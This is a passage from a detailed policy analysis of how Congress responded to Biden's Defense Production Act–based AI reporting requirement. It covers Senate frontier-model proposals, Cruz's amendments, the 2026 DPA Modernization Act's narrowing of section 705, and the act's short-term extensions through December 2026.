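Rounds was well placed to write such a law because he belonged to the Senate's four-member working group on AI, with Majority Leader Chuck Schumer and Senators Martin Heinrich and Todd Young. Senators Mitt Romney (R-Utah), Jerry Moran (R-Kansas), Jack Reed (D-Rhode Island) and Angus King (I-Maine) sent the group a letter on 16 April 2024. They proposed a permanent framework against four "extreme risks": the use of AI to develop biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons.

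The letter described Biden's reporting requirement without mentioning the DPA or criticizing him, adopted the same threshold of 10^26 operations, and proposed to go further. Developers would notify an overseer before starting a training run. They would build in safeguards against the four risks and follow cybersecurity standards, and they might have to report on both. They would also need a license to release a model, with terms that depended on how dangerous it was. A low-risk model could be released as open source, while a riskier one might go only to vetted customers. The overseer could be the Commerce Department, the Department of Energy, a new agency, or a body drawn from several agencies like the one that reviews foreign takeovers.

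The senators presented their framework as the start of a discussion and took comments until 17 May, according to *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Senator Jack Reed's office. On 19 December 2024, they and Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, which would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department.

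| | Biden's order, section 4.2 | April 2024 letter | December 2024 bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Report current and planned training | Notify the overseer before a run begins | No separate notice |
| Safety and security | Report test results and protective measures | Adopt safeguards and security standards, and possibly report on them | Follow federal testing and security standards, and report on doing so |
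| Computing power | Whoever has a large cluster reports its location and capacity | Sellers and renters report large purchases or use | Owners of large data centers report their names and locations |
| Release | No approval needed | Evaluation and a license | Evaluation, then a possible review of up to 90 days; the office may prohibit release |
| Maximum penalty | $10,000 and a year in prison, under the DPA | None stated | $1 million a day; 10 years in prison for knowingly releasing a prohibited model |

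The bill was milder than the letter in some respects. It dropped the notice before training, replaced the license with a power to prohibit release, and required less information about data centers than Biden's order had. The sponsors promised a "presumption of approval" in *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, published by Senator Maggie Hassan's office. The bill's provisions on review do not include that phrase, but they let the office responsible for review choose not to review a model, and they required it to explain any prohibition and allow an appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. Even so, the bill contained the approval process that McMorris Rodgers had wrongly seen in the order.

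The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee about two weeks before that Congress ended, and Romney was about to retire. The AGORA database of AI legislation lists it as defunct. Because so little time was left, its failure is weak evidence of how many senators would have voted for it.

The list of sponsors is more informative. Rounds, who had received the April letter, did not join the bill, and neither did Cruz or Thune, the two senators who planned to change the DPA. Their preference for legislation may still have been sincere, since a senator could want a reporting law and still refuse to let an official block a product. Thune had introduced his own bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, in November 2023. Their Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act would have required organizations that used AI for important decisions about people, such as those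 on credit or jobs, to send the Commerce Department reports on how they managed the risks. It would have regulated uses of AI rather than the training of powerful models, but Thune evidently did not object to every mandatory report.

Two years after he challenged Raimondo, Obernolte went further. He and Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a bill that would require large developers to undergo independent audits and provide transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

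Mace wanted narrower legislation. She told her subcommittee that Congress should close loopholes where existing law did not cover a harmful use of AI, and gave her own bill on deepfake pornography as an example. A call for legislation could therefore mean a license for frontier models, a report on how a bank uses AI, or no duty on model developers at all.

### What a statute would and would not settle

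Much of the legal dispute is about what the Defense Production Act is for. Congress has widened the Act's definition of "national defense" several times. That is hard to reconcile with the National Taxpayers Union's argument, in *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing Should Prompt Congressional Reevaluation*, that past reauthorizations show Congress has always been wary of giving the President broad powers.

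The Commerce Department also ordinarily used surveys more broadly than Chilson had suggested. In July 2024 Thea Kendler, the assistant secretary in charge of export controls, told senators that the department's "highly confidential and bespoke surveys" also informed its use of those controls and the government's approach to national security issues (Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs, *Advancing National Security Through Export Controls, Investment Security, and the Defense Production Act*, 2026). If that is a proper use of section 705, a survey of AI developers looks fairly normal. But export controls rest on a different law, and a habit of using survey answers for other purposes does not prove that Congress authorized it. Under a separate reporting statute, AI developers' duty to report would not depend on this question.

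A statute would not settle whether reporting is itself a burden. Under the proposed rule, each quarterly report would have covered the past three months and plans for the next six. A company that no longer met the criteria would have had to file seven more reports in a row, over nearly two years, confirming that nothing had changed. The paperwork would cost a leading AI developer very little. The objectors worried more about the pressure officials could apply once they knew a company's plans, and a statute would not remove that worry.

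The two sides also disagreed about who makes decisions when Congress does not legislate. Connolly saw the lack of legislation as a failure. Mace said Congress was "moving cautiously" on purpose and had "wisely" not authorized the administration to regulate AI differently from other technologies. Timmons attributed the small number of new laws to a reaction to the previous Congress's spending.

Some of Congress's silence was certainly deliberate. Chatterjee and Bordelon reported that Republican staff on the Senate Commerce Committee were slowing down all AI regulation that came through it, while members of their party complained that Biden had not left the subject to Congress. In September 2023, Arati Prabhakar, the President's science adviser, made clear that the administration would write AI rules whether or not Congress passed a law (The Washington Times, 2023).

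Thierer told Nextgov/FCW, in *Trump pledges to ax Biden's AI executive order*, that the order had politicized the issue and "derailed the bipartisan momentum for legislative action". The order may have reduced Republican support for legislation. But Romney, Moran and their colleagues wrote their proposal after the order and adopted its threshold, so at least two Republicans were willing to build on it.

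Whether the silence in 2024 was due to caution, obstruction or neglect, members of Congress who thought Biden had misread section 705 could amend it without waiting for a court to rule against him.

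## Whether the objections produced changes to the law

Section 705 had not changed by August 2026. That month, the Congressional Research Service quoted it as still letting the President demand whatever information is "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to carry out the act. Biden had relied on that phrase nearly three years earlier to require reports from AI developers. Opponents had tried to undo his order, and a House committee had voted to delete most of the phrase, but these efforts were largely separate. Ted Cruz's amendment against the order would not have changed section 705. The House bill would narrow section 705 for every purpose, and AI seems to have had little to do with the bill.

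### The plan to change the act

In January 2024 Chatterjee and Bordelon reported in Politico that Senators Cruz of Texas and John Thune of South Dakota planned to change the DPA. Cruz was the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, and Thune was the second-ranking Republican in the Senate. It is unclear whether the senators ever drafted legislative text.

Cruz's committee oversees much of the Commerce Department's work on AI, but the Senate Banking Committee has jurisdiction over DPA legislation. To amend section 705, Cruz would have needed to win the Banking Committee's cooperation, get a vote on the Senate floor, or attach the amendment to a larger bill such as the NDAA. Democrats also controlled the Senate in 2024.

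The House Financial Services Committee had jurisdiction over the DPA and a Republican majority. On 12 March 2024, its national security subcommittee held the House's first hearing on the act in over a decade, according to the advocacy group Americans for Prosperity. The hearing was about how to refocus the act on national security when Congress next renewed it. Blaine Luetkemeyer, the Missouri Republican who chaired the hearing, entered into the record a letter from the group's affiliated foundation. *Preventing Abuse of the Defense Production Act* (Schmidt and Kimbrell 2024) argues that the act lets the President centrally plan industry for national defense but lacks checks and balances and transparency requirements. It also argues that the government has abused the act for other purposes, especially during the COVID-19 pandemic.

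The foundation's campaign also covered the Strategic Petroleum Reserve and the National Emergencies Act, so a reform could satisfy critics like the foundation without mentioning AI. The National Taxpayers Union, which did cite the AI order, asked Congress to consider "targeted reforms" before it renewed the Defense Production Act.

### Cruz's amendments of July 2024

On 31 July 2024 the Senate Commerce Committee took up several AI bills. One was the Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act, introduced by Maria Cantwell, the Washington Democrat who chaired the committee, and Todd Young, an Indiana Republican. It would have authorized the AI Safety Institute, a body within NIST, to develop voluntary standards.

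Cruz had filed dozens of amendments. One, which had no co-sponsors, would have replaced the whole bill, according to Axios' *Senate Commerce leaders splinter on AI* (2024). It would have imposed a ten-year moratorium on the AI regulations in Biden's order, in the AI Bill of Rights (a nonbinding 2022 White House document) and in any similar document. It would also have required Congress to approve every major AI rule from the Commerce Department.

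The moratorium would presumably have suspended the AI reporting requirement for ten years, if a duty to report counts as a regulation. The approval clause might have had less effect, because the reporting rule that the department proposed six weeks later might not have counted as major. Federal law generally treats a rule as major if it is likely to affect the economy by $100 million or more a year, and the proposed rule would have applied to only a few companies. Neither clause, as Axios described them, would have amended section 705.

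Cruz also offered a simpler amendment to rescind the order. The committee blocked it 14 to 12, along party lines, according to Communications Daily's *Senate Republicans Suggest Trump Should Rescind Biden's AI EO* (2024). Cantwell objected that the order was not "in any of the legislation before us today". Cruz claimed that her bill and several others were meant to expand the order. He also reminded the committee that the platform Republicans had just adopted in Milwaukee called for repealing it, as FedScoop reported.

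He did not mention the DPA in his prepared opening statement, which appears in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*. He objected instead to regulatory capture, arguing that AI companies exaggerate the dangers of their products, place former employees in government to write the rules, and then applaud rules that protect them from smaller competitors. He wanted AI legislation to be "incremental and targeted". These objections would apply to a reporting duty that Congress enacted as much as to one that Biden imposed.

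The 14-12 vote is weak evidence of what senators thought of the DPA, because most of Biden's order did not depend on the act and a senator could have wanted to keep or repeal the order for many reasons. The amendment would have repealed the order if it had become law, but the next President could have used section 705 to issue a similar one.

At the same meeting, the committee amended Thune and Klobuchar's AI bill and approved it by voice vote, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Executive Session* (2024). As introduced, that bill also required reports to the Commerce Department. Voice votes don't record names, so Cruz may have opposed it, but nobody insisted on a roll call. Somebody did insist on one for a bill on shared computing resources for AI research, which passed 19-7. The committee's Republicans apparently found Thune's bill much easier to accept than Biden's order.

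Cantwell and Young's bill also passed by voice vote. It reached the Senate calendar on 18 December 2024, according to The Lobby News' *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024*, and went no further before that Congress ended in early January. Trump then rescinded Biden's order. Republicans who had wanted to amend the DPA because of the order had less reason to hurry.

### The defense bills and a budget amendment

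The NDAA was another possible route, since Congress passes one every year and members attach unrelated measures to it. In September 2024 Senate negotiators released a package of 93 amendments to the fiscal 2025 bill. The AI amendments included Schumer's proposal for a center of excellence for AI-enabled weapons, according to Axios' *The tech provisions in the Senate NDAA amendment package* (2024). The fiscal 2026 law has a subtitle on AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

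Section 705 still contained the words giving the President discretion in August 2026, so neither year's law had removed them. Members file hundreds of NDAA amendments each year, and a proposal to limit section 705 may be among the many that failed unnoticed.

A Louisiana Republican senator proposed to prohibit the use of DPA funds without the approval of Congress, according to Bill Sponsor's *Senate Amendment 2772 to Senate Amendment 2360*. The amendment was meant for the budget bill that eventually gave the DPA $1 billion. Senate rules keep provisions that do not change spending or revenue out of such bills unless 60 senators vote to set the rules aside. The senator did not get 60 votes on 30 June 2025, so the chair ruled the amendment out of order. It would have restrained loans and purchases under Title III far more than reporting, since a department hardly needs DPA funds to send companies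 a questionnaire.

### What the 2026 House bill would do to section 705

Warren Davidson, an Ohio Republican, introduced the DPA Modernization Act of 2026 on 25 February 2026 with two other Republicans and two Democrats. The House Financial Services Committee approved it a week later by 41 votes to 0, according to FastDemocracy's *DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, and formally reported it to the House on 15 April. The bill would renew the act to 2031 and reorganize much of it. The reported text, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), would change section 705 as follows:

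| Subject | Section 705 now | Section 705 under the bill |
|---|---|---|
| When the President may demand information | When "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to enforce or administer the act | When "necessary" to enforce or administer the act |
| Studies of the industrial base | He may obtain information "in order to" perform them | He may obtain information "essential to" perform them |
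| Maximum fine for willful refusal to report | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| Maximum fine for an official who breaks confidentiality | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| Sensitive personal information | No special rule | The President may not use the section to obtain it |

The bill would not change who must answer, how the President may inquire or the maximum prison term.

#### The President's discretion

The bill would remove the broad discretion on which Biden's order relied. The President may currently collect information he considers appropriate, even if the government does not need it. Under the bill, the information would have to be necessary, and the law would no longer leave that judgment to him.

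The drafters struck "or appropriate" from both this provision and the main power in Title I, which suggests that they wanted a stricter test in both places. Updating old-fashioned wording would not explain that deletion. It might explain why they removed "in his discretion", since they changed "he" to "the President" throughout the act, but they could have written "in the President's discretion" instead, much as they changed "his or her" to "the Director's" elsewhere.

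Under the bill, Title I would still let the President order a company to put a government contract first if he "deems" the contract necessary for defense. Section 705, which covers the power to require information, would have no equivalent wording, so in this respect the bill would restrict that power more tightly than the Title I power.

A court would have to decide how strict the new test was. Government lawyers could cite *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819), in which the Supreme Court read "necessary" in the Constitution to mean little more than useful. A company resisting a demand for information would have a good reply, because Congress would just have deleted the looser alternative, "or appropriate", and courts usually assume that such a deletion changes the law. Judges would probably give some weight to the President's view of what he needed, but less than under the present wording.

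The Congressional Research Service's overview of the bill does not mention this change. Its passage on information quotes the current wording in full, then covers the fines and the personal data. A senator who relied on the overview could miss the part of the bill that matters most to AI developers.

#### Industry studies and the case for AI reports

Changing "in order to" to "essential to" may matter more for AI than the loss of discretion. The change affects the 2003 sentence on industry studies, which the Commerce Department had planned to use to require AI reports. Under the bill, the department would have to show that it could not complete a study without the information.

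Some of the reports would pass easily. A study of whether the AI industry can support national defense needs information on which companies build large models and what kinds they build. It probably also needs the location and capacity of large computing clusters. The department could make a fair case for asking how companies protect their models, because the military cannot depend on a model that an enemy could disable.

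Requiring developers to report test results for dangerous capabilities is harder to justify. They might help the government decide whether to invest in defenses, but officials could study the industry's capacity without the test results.

The department could fall back on the argument that the test results were necessary to administer some other part of the act, since under the 2003 sentence the President's authority "includes" industry studies but is not confined to them. A judge might wonder, though, why Congress had required information to be essential to a study if the President could obtain it on another ground. The bill would probably allow a census of AI developers and their computing power but leave the reporting of safety tests in serious doubt.

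#### Fines, personal data and lawsuits

The bill would raise the fine for breaking confidentiality, and would also raise the maximum fine for disobeying a Title I order from $10,000 to $100,000. These increases look more like an adjustment for inflation than a policy on information. By comparison, Romney's December 2024 bill would have fined AI developers up to $1 million a day. The larger fine for breaking confidentiality might make officials more careful with a developer's secrets, but it would not deter a foreign hacker.

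The new protection for personal data covers any information that identifies a person and whose loss or disclosure could cause "substantial harm, embarrassment, inconvenience, or unfairness". It would probably prevent the government from using section 705 to demand users' private conversations with a chatbot or a training dataset full of medical records, neither of which Biden's order had required. It would not protect the corporate information that Mace and Villasenor had mostly worried about, such as descriptions of how a company guards its model weights.

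Another clause would send every civil lawsuit challenging an action under the DPA to the Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit, so a California AI developer could not challenge a reporting rule in its local federal court. The developer could presumably still refuse to answer a subpoena and defend itself if the government asked a district court to enforce it, since the bill leaves that procedure in place.

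The bill would also require the President to issue regulations for the act within 360 days, a step now left to his discretion. It would end those regulations' exemption from the general federal law on public notice and comment. But the bill does not clearly forbid a mandatory survey without a published rule, like the one the Commerce Department sent to AI companies in January 2024.

### A new reason to study AI

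Artificial intelligence appears by name only in a clause that would create a Subcommittee on Emerging Technology within the Defense Production Act Committee, an existing group of officials from the agencies that use the act. The subcommittee would study and report annually on the "effects or potential benefits" of certain technologies on activities essential to national defense, and on how industries and agencies could use them to become more efficient, encourage innovation and fill gaps in supply chains.

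The subcommittee would decide for itself which technologies to cover. It would have to consider six fields:

- AI and robotics;
- biotechnology;
- cryptography and quantum computing;
- materials science;
- semiconductors;
- space.

The clause gives the subcommittee no power to demand anything from companies, and most of the tasks it assigns concern the benefits of AI rather than its dangers. Yet it might strengthen the legal case for requiring reports from AI developers. An administration now has to build its own argument that studying AI models is part of administering the act, as the Commerce Department did in 2024. If the bill passed and the subcommittee chose to cover AI, the act would require officials to analyze AI's "effects" on national defense, a term broad enough to include harmful ones. The government could then argue that it needed information from the companies that make the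 models.

The bill would also add public health emergency preparedness to the definition of "national defense", a change that the Congressional Research Service connects with the pandemic. Officials preparing for an outbreak want to know whether an AI model could help someone create a dangerous virus. They could argue that the new definition made the results of tests for this necessary, although those results might not be essential to an industry study. Congress would tighten the standard for demanding information while adding to the purposes for which the government could need it.

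Some members had objected to Biden's use of Title III for clean energy technologies, according to the Congressional Research Service. The bill would add a section forbidding the President to deny financial support under that title because of the energy source involved, except when the support is for producing energy. He could still support clean energy. The section shows that the drafters were willing to write a rule for a particular industry, but they wrote none about demanding information from AI developers.

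The bill also does little to answer the complaint about transparency under section 705. Each agency would have to report annually on its actions under the powers to give orders and provide finance, and on certain uses of voluntary agreements and the executive reserve. These requirements do not cover the power to demand information. An agency could therefore survey AI developers and leave the survey out of its annual report, though it could choose to describe the survey as part of its strategy. The overview says that the bill broadens the collection of information, but this refers to reports like these, which agencies would owe to other officials, and not to reports from companies.

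### An emergency condition in Title I only

Chilson and Mace had argued that Biden used an emergency power when there was no emergency. The bill contains an emergency condition, but it is in Title I, so it would not have affected the AI reporting requirement.

Under the new condition, the President could control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only to address a national emergency he had declared, a natural disaster he had declared under federal disaster law, or a public health emergency that the Secretary of Health and Human Services had determined to exist. The controls could last up to a year, and the President could extend them by up to 180 days after reporting to Congress that national defense required it. He would still have to find that the material was scarce and essential to defense.

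The Congressional Research Service describes the three conditions as limits on invoking Title I in general, but the bill adds them only to the subsection on controlling distribution in the civilian market. An order requiring a company to fill a military contract before its other work would not need a declared emergency. It would only have to meet the necessity test, from which the bill removes the words "or appropriate".

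This follows a fairly sensible order of severity. Deciding who may buy a scarce material affects every customer in a market, while giving one contract priority affects far fewer. A demand for information does not directly affect production, and the bill would not require an emergency for it.

The objectors therefore got part of what they wanted, but in a different part of the act. Under the bill, a President could still require AI developers to report in peacetime, every year, while the act remained in force and the information met the new test. Mace's complaint that the power had "no logical sunset" would still apply. Committee members already had suitable wording and could have added it to section 705 too if they had believed that section should be an emergency power.

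### From the committee to the House defense bill

The committee's report, as quoted by the Congressional Research Service, gave a general reason for revising the act: presidents had "increasingly deployed" its powers "to address high-profile issues". The Service's own account of recent uses covers the pandemic, the war in Ukraine, clean energy, minerals and fossil fuels, but does not mention the AI reporting requirement. It also describes the Defense Department's purchase of $400 million of preferred stock in MP Materials, a rare earths company, which led some members of Congress to ask about the legal basis.

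The 41-0 vote does not show a unanimous judgment on Biden's order. Members were voting on a long bill that offered something to many of them, including limits on government shareholdings and support for critical minerals, and they may have given the change to section 705 little thought. Still, no Democrat on the committee considered the change a reason to vote against the bill. By then, a stricter test for demanding information was not a partisan issue in this committee, and it may never have been one.

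AI came up when the committee met, but in a different dispute. Rep. Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, proposed an amendment to stop the government from retaliating against technology companies that restrict dangerous uses of their products (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, *Rep. Sam Liccardo Forces Vote on Pentagon’s Misguided AI Posture*, 2026). The amendment failed (Nextgov, *House amendment responding to Pentagon-Anthropic conflict fails committee vote*, 2026).

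In June 2026 Davidson tried to add the bill to the House's fiscal 2027 NDAA as a new subtitle called "DPA Modernization" (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). The amendment's changes to Title I match those in the committee's bill, including the three emergency conditions and the removal of "or appropriate".

The House passed the defense bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, after adopting a renewal of the DPA through 2031, according to Defense Daily's *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY ‘27 NDAA*. The renewal was very probably Davidson's amendment, which had the same subject and end date. If the amendment also kept the committee's changes to section 705, the full House approved a narrower power to demand information. The close vote was on the whole bill, so it does not measure support for the DPA provisions.

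Picon (2026) reported in *House passes NDAA with energy, minerals language* that the defense bill faced opposition in the Senate from Democrats protesting the war with Iran. By mid-August, no senator had introduced a companion to Davidson's original bill.

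## Whether the expiry date gave the objectors leverage

Davidson's bill had no Senate companion, but the DPA was due to expire on 30 September 2025. Members have a better chance of changing a law when their colleagues need to renew it, so opponents of the AI reporting requirement could have made a change to section 705 a condition of renewing the act. That deadline came too late to be much use to them, because Trump revoked the 2023 AI order on 20 January, eight months before the act expired.

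### How an expiry date works as leverage

Critics of a permanent law need enough votes to change it, usually 60 in the Senate, but when a law has an expiry date, its supporters need enough votes to renew it. A member whose vote they need can ask for something in return, and can benefit from delay because supporters grow more anxious as the date approaches. Members also attach unrelated measures to a bill that must pass, since its leaders will accept a lot to stop it from failing.

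The pressure to renew the Act depends on what a lapse would stop. Agencies use Title I by giving contracts and orders a priority rating. *Defense Production Act Lapse* (Ramish, Prince and Amorosi, 2025) quotes Government Accountability Office (GAO) figures showing that agencies issued more than 2.5 million of these from fiscal 2018 to 2024. At that average rate, they would issue about 42,000 in 43 days, the length of the 2025 lapse.

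During a lapse, agencies cannot issue new rated contracts or add a rating to an old one. Existing rated contracts continue, and the law still protects a company that delays a commercial customer's order to fill a rated one. Ramish and colleagues read the law as arguably letting agencies place new rated orders under contracts that already have a rating. Luke Nicastro of the Congressional Research Service told a House subcommittee in March 2024 that a lapse would presumably halt the Defense Department's 56 active Title III projects. But section 717 protects payments under agreements the government made before the expiry date, so he was probably right only about new commitments.

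A lapse is therefore awkward for the Pentagon at first and damaging if it lasts. The AI objectors would have had to risk the military's priority orders to get rid of a questionnaire for a few companies, and their colleagues might well have doubted that they would do it. At the same hearing Juan Vargas, a California Democrat, said that nobody there wanted to get rid of the act, and nobody contradicted him.

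The threat weakens further once Congress gets used to passing short renewals without changes, because a deadlock then probably leads to a few more months of the existing text. For section 705, that favors anyone who wants the President to keep his discretion.

### Three extensions in ten months

Congress last gave the Defense Production Act a long renewal in 2018, when the fiscal 2019 NDAA extended it to 30 September 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service. Government funding also expired that day, the last of the fiscal year. Congress renewed neither in time, so the act lapsed just as the government shut down.

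Trump signed H.R. 5371 (Public Law 119-37) on 12 November 2025, ending a 43-day gap in funding, according to Holland & Knight (2025). The same law renewed the DPA until 30 January 2026. The renewal attracted so little notice that five days later Ramish and colleagues still described the DPA as lapsed in a note to government contractors. If the Commerce Department's proposed rule on quarterly AI reports had been in force that autumn, developers could have questioned for six weeks whether they had to obey it.

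The Defense Production Act did not lapse a second time in January because the fiscal 2026 NDAA, Public Law 119-60, had already moved its expiry date to 30 September 2026. Trump signed the NDAA on 18 December 2025 after both chambers passed it by wide margins (Wilson, 2025, *FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*).

That extension came from the Senate. A bill there, S. 1452, would have moved the date from 30 September 2025 to 30 September 2026 and changed nothing else, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Senate's version of the NDAA contained a similar one-year extension. The final text appeared in December, more than two months into the extra year. Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, welcomed it as the renewal she had introduced with Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chair (Senate Banking Committee, *Warren Statement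 on Bipartisan Reauthorization of Defense Production Act*, 2025). She was very probably referring to S. 1452.

The latest extension was in H.R. 6500, which began as a bill on trade with Africa. The Senate replaced its text with a temporary funding law and passed it 90 to 6 on 8 August 2026. The House agreed 370 to 48 on 1 September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. Trump signed it the next day, as the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026) confirms.

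Section 2004 of that law changes the expiry date in section 717(a) of the DPA from September 30 to December 11, 2026. The section appears in the Congressional Record (2026) between an extension for the Food for Peace Act and one for fees under the Toxic Substances Control Act. Nobody who spoke in the House debate that day mentioned the DPA.

| Law | Signed | New expiry date | Main purpose of the law |
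|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2019 NDAA (Public Law 115-232) | 2018 | 30 September 2025 | Defense policy |
| *None: the act lapsed until 12 November 2025* | | | |
| H.R. 5371 (Public Law 119-37) | 12 November 2025 | 30 January 2026 | Ending the shutdown |
| Fiscal 2026 NDAA (Public Law 119-60) | 18 December 2025 | 30 September 2026 | Defense policy |
| H.R. 6500 | 2 September 2026 | 11 December 2026 | Temporary funding |

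As of 6 December 2026, five days before the new expiry date, no law was known to have extended the DPA again. Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026), published on 29 October, predicted one of three outcomes: a large package of full-year funding, another temporary funding law into January or March 2027, or a mixture of the two. The fiscal 2027 NDAA, to which the House had added a five-year renewal of the DPA, was stuck because the Senate had failed to end debate on whether to take up its own version. Any negotiation would therefore have to be informal. But Congress has enacted an NDAA for 65 years in a row, which gives its leaders a strong reason to finish this one.

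### What the hearings were about

The House Financial Services subcommittee that handles the DPA held its first reauthorization hearing on 12 March 2024, while Biden's order was in force and nine days before Mace's hearing on "White House overreach". Timmons and Pressley, who took opposite sides at Mace's hearing, both sat on the full Financial Services Committee but not on this subcommittee. The subcommittee's hearing was a good time to raise the dispute over AI if it was going to affect the renewal.

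The transcript of the House Financial Services Committee's *Mission Critical* (2024) shows that the AI reporting requirement came up twice in the 82-minute hearing. Luetkemeyer listed recent uses of the act in his opening statement and said that compelling companies to report on their AI work was more controversial than Biden's support for making essential medicines. Later, Young Kim, a California Republican, called the AI order "a seemingly novel use" of Title VII and asked whether anyone had used the act this way before.

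Nicastro answered that the Commerce Department had long used Title VII to assess the industrial base, but that as far as he knew, none of those assessments had been about AI. He suggested that it was up to Congress to consider which subjects were appropriate. Burchett asked much the same question at Mace's hearing nine days later but got no such answer.

Jeffrey Nadaner, a former Pentagon official who had run the DPA program, instead told Kim that surveys were "a very old way of doing things" because companies could now look up supply chains in commercial software with a few keystrokes. His employer, Govini, sells such software. Neither he nor Nicastro said the AI reporting requirement was illegal, and Kim moved on to whether American factories could increase weapons production quickly in a war.

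Todd Tucker of the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, said that both Trump and Biden had used the possibility of mandatory demands for information under Title VII to get more voluntary agreements from industry. This is close to what Thierer called jawboning and should have interested the objectors more, but nobody asked Tucker about it. Otherwise, AI came up mainly as something the military might buy or help companies make, such as drones that use it.

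The witnesses disagreed about what the act should cover. Nadaner (2024) supported renewal "contingent on certain revisions and reforms". He wanted to confine the act to military systems and services that society cannot function without, and give the program more loans, faster permits and its own technical experts. Roger Zakheim of the Ronald Reagan Institute wanted Congress to return to the 1950 definition of "national defense" and spend more on munitions, ships and materials. Tucker replied that the act had served the civilian economy from the beginning. Luetkemeyer was uneasy about Biden's use of the act for baby formula and asked whether the law needed a narrower definition, while Democrats such as Bill Foster of Illinois wanted to keep it flexible.

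A narrower definition could have helped the AI objectors without mentioning AI, since it would also have narrowed section 705. But the 1950 wording might not have helped them. As quoted in *Mission Critical* (Nicastro, 2024), it covered any government department "directly or indirectly concerned with the national defense", and the Commerce Department could easily have claimed to be one.

At a second hearing on 8 May 2024, the subcommittee heard from Thea Kendler, whose bureau at the Commerce Department had sent the mandatory AI survey that January. *Mission Critical* (2024), a summary by the securities industry association SIFMA, lists competition with China and the defense industrial base as the hearing's main topics.

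Davidson chaired the subcommittee by 12 June 2025, when it took up the act again, and AI developers no longer had to report anything. Levin (2025), in *Evaluating the Defense Production Act*, testified for the Congressional Research Service. He described section 705 under the heading "Industrial Base Assessments" and did not mention AI there or in his account of how recent presidents had used the act. GAO's (2025) recommendation at the hearing was that the Federal Emergency Management Agency collect and share lessons from Title III. Davidson later said that the June hearing and a July briefing had given members "a fundamental overview" of the act, according to the House Financial Services Committee's *Securing the Supply Chain*.

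At a hearing on an Ohio air force base on 13 August 2025, Davidson said he wanted faster agreements, more flexible contracts and more freedom in using the money, according to Ankura's *5 Key Takeaways From The House Financial Services Committee Hearing* (2025). Members and witnesses urged Congress to renew the act before 30 September. Lawmakers also called for federal investment in the supply of critical minerals, according to *Minerals a focus in hearing on Defense Production Act* (Picon, 2025).

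The Senate Banking Committee held a hearing on 22 May 2025, where Jerry McGinn of George Mason University argued for renewing the Defense Production Act (McGinn, 2025, *The Imperative of Defense Production Act (DPA) Reauthorization*). The committee's leaders supported a simple extension.

### Clean energy, minerals and money

Most of the argument over the act was about Title III. In 2022 Biden invoked the act to increase production of solar panel parts, heat pumps and other energy technologies, and Congress gave the program $500 million in that year's Inflation Reduction Act, half of it for clean energy. At the March 2024 hearing Dan Meuser, a Pennsylvania Republican, complained about the $250 million for heat pumps. Andy Barr, a Kentucky Republican, was alarmed that none of the $500 million had gone to core defense needs. Tucker and several Democrats answered that energy had been part of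 the act's purpose for decades and that military bases cannot run without it.

Members who disliked these projects wrote bills against them by name. In the Congress that ended in January 2025, H.R. 7601 would have prohibited use of the act for electric vehicles and H.R. 7602 for solar panels. In the next Congress, H.R. 4835 and S. 3530 would have stopped the President, in certain cases, from refusing Title III money to a company because it worked with fossil fuels. The Congressional Research Service gives these bills as examples of proposed changes, and none of its examples is about AI reporting. There may have been a bill on AI reporting, but it was evidently not prominent.

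The parties disagreed less about critical minerals. Barr and Maxine Waters, the committee's senior Democrat, both worried about China's control of them. Barr said that China had temporarily cut off exports of gallium, germanium and graphite in 2023, and that the minerals in the American defense stockpile were worth $1.3 billion, less than 9% of what the Defense Department required. He blamed the administration for obstructing mines, and Waters asked what the country would do if China refused to sell. Both concerns led to more spending under Title III.

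That raised the question of how large the DPA Fund, which pays for Title III projects, should be. Congress put about $952 million into it over the ten fiscal years to 2019, and at least $4.4 billion over the next six, according to Levin. For fiscal 2027 alone, the Defense Department asked for about $30.4 billion in DPA funding, according to the Congressional Research Service. The law now lets the fund carry up to $750 million in unspent money from one year to the next. In 2024 the department asked to raise that limit to $1 billion, and Davidson's bill would raise it to $2 billion. The bill would also restrict government purchases of company shares, such as the stake in MP Materials.

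All these disputes were about who got public money and on what terms. The AI reporting requirement had cost the Treasury little and applied to only a few companies, and after January 2025 to none. A member who could ask for only one thing in return for a vote had more important things to ask for.

### Why the extensions were short

Disagreement over the act is one possible reason for the short extension. Ramish and colleagues wrote that the act expired "amid ongoing policy debate over the statute's scope". The House committee wanted to rewrite it, while the leaders of the Senate committee had proposed changing only its expiry date. A short extension gives the two chambers time to work out changes and keeps the next deadline close. If Congress had renewed the act unchanged for five years in December 2025, Davidson would have lost his best chance of getting a rewrite through the Senate.

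This disagreement did not appear to involve AI. The House committee approved a narrower section 705 with no votes against, and there is no sign that any senator held up renewal because of it.

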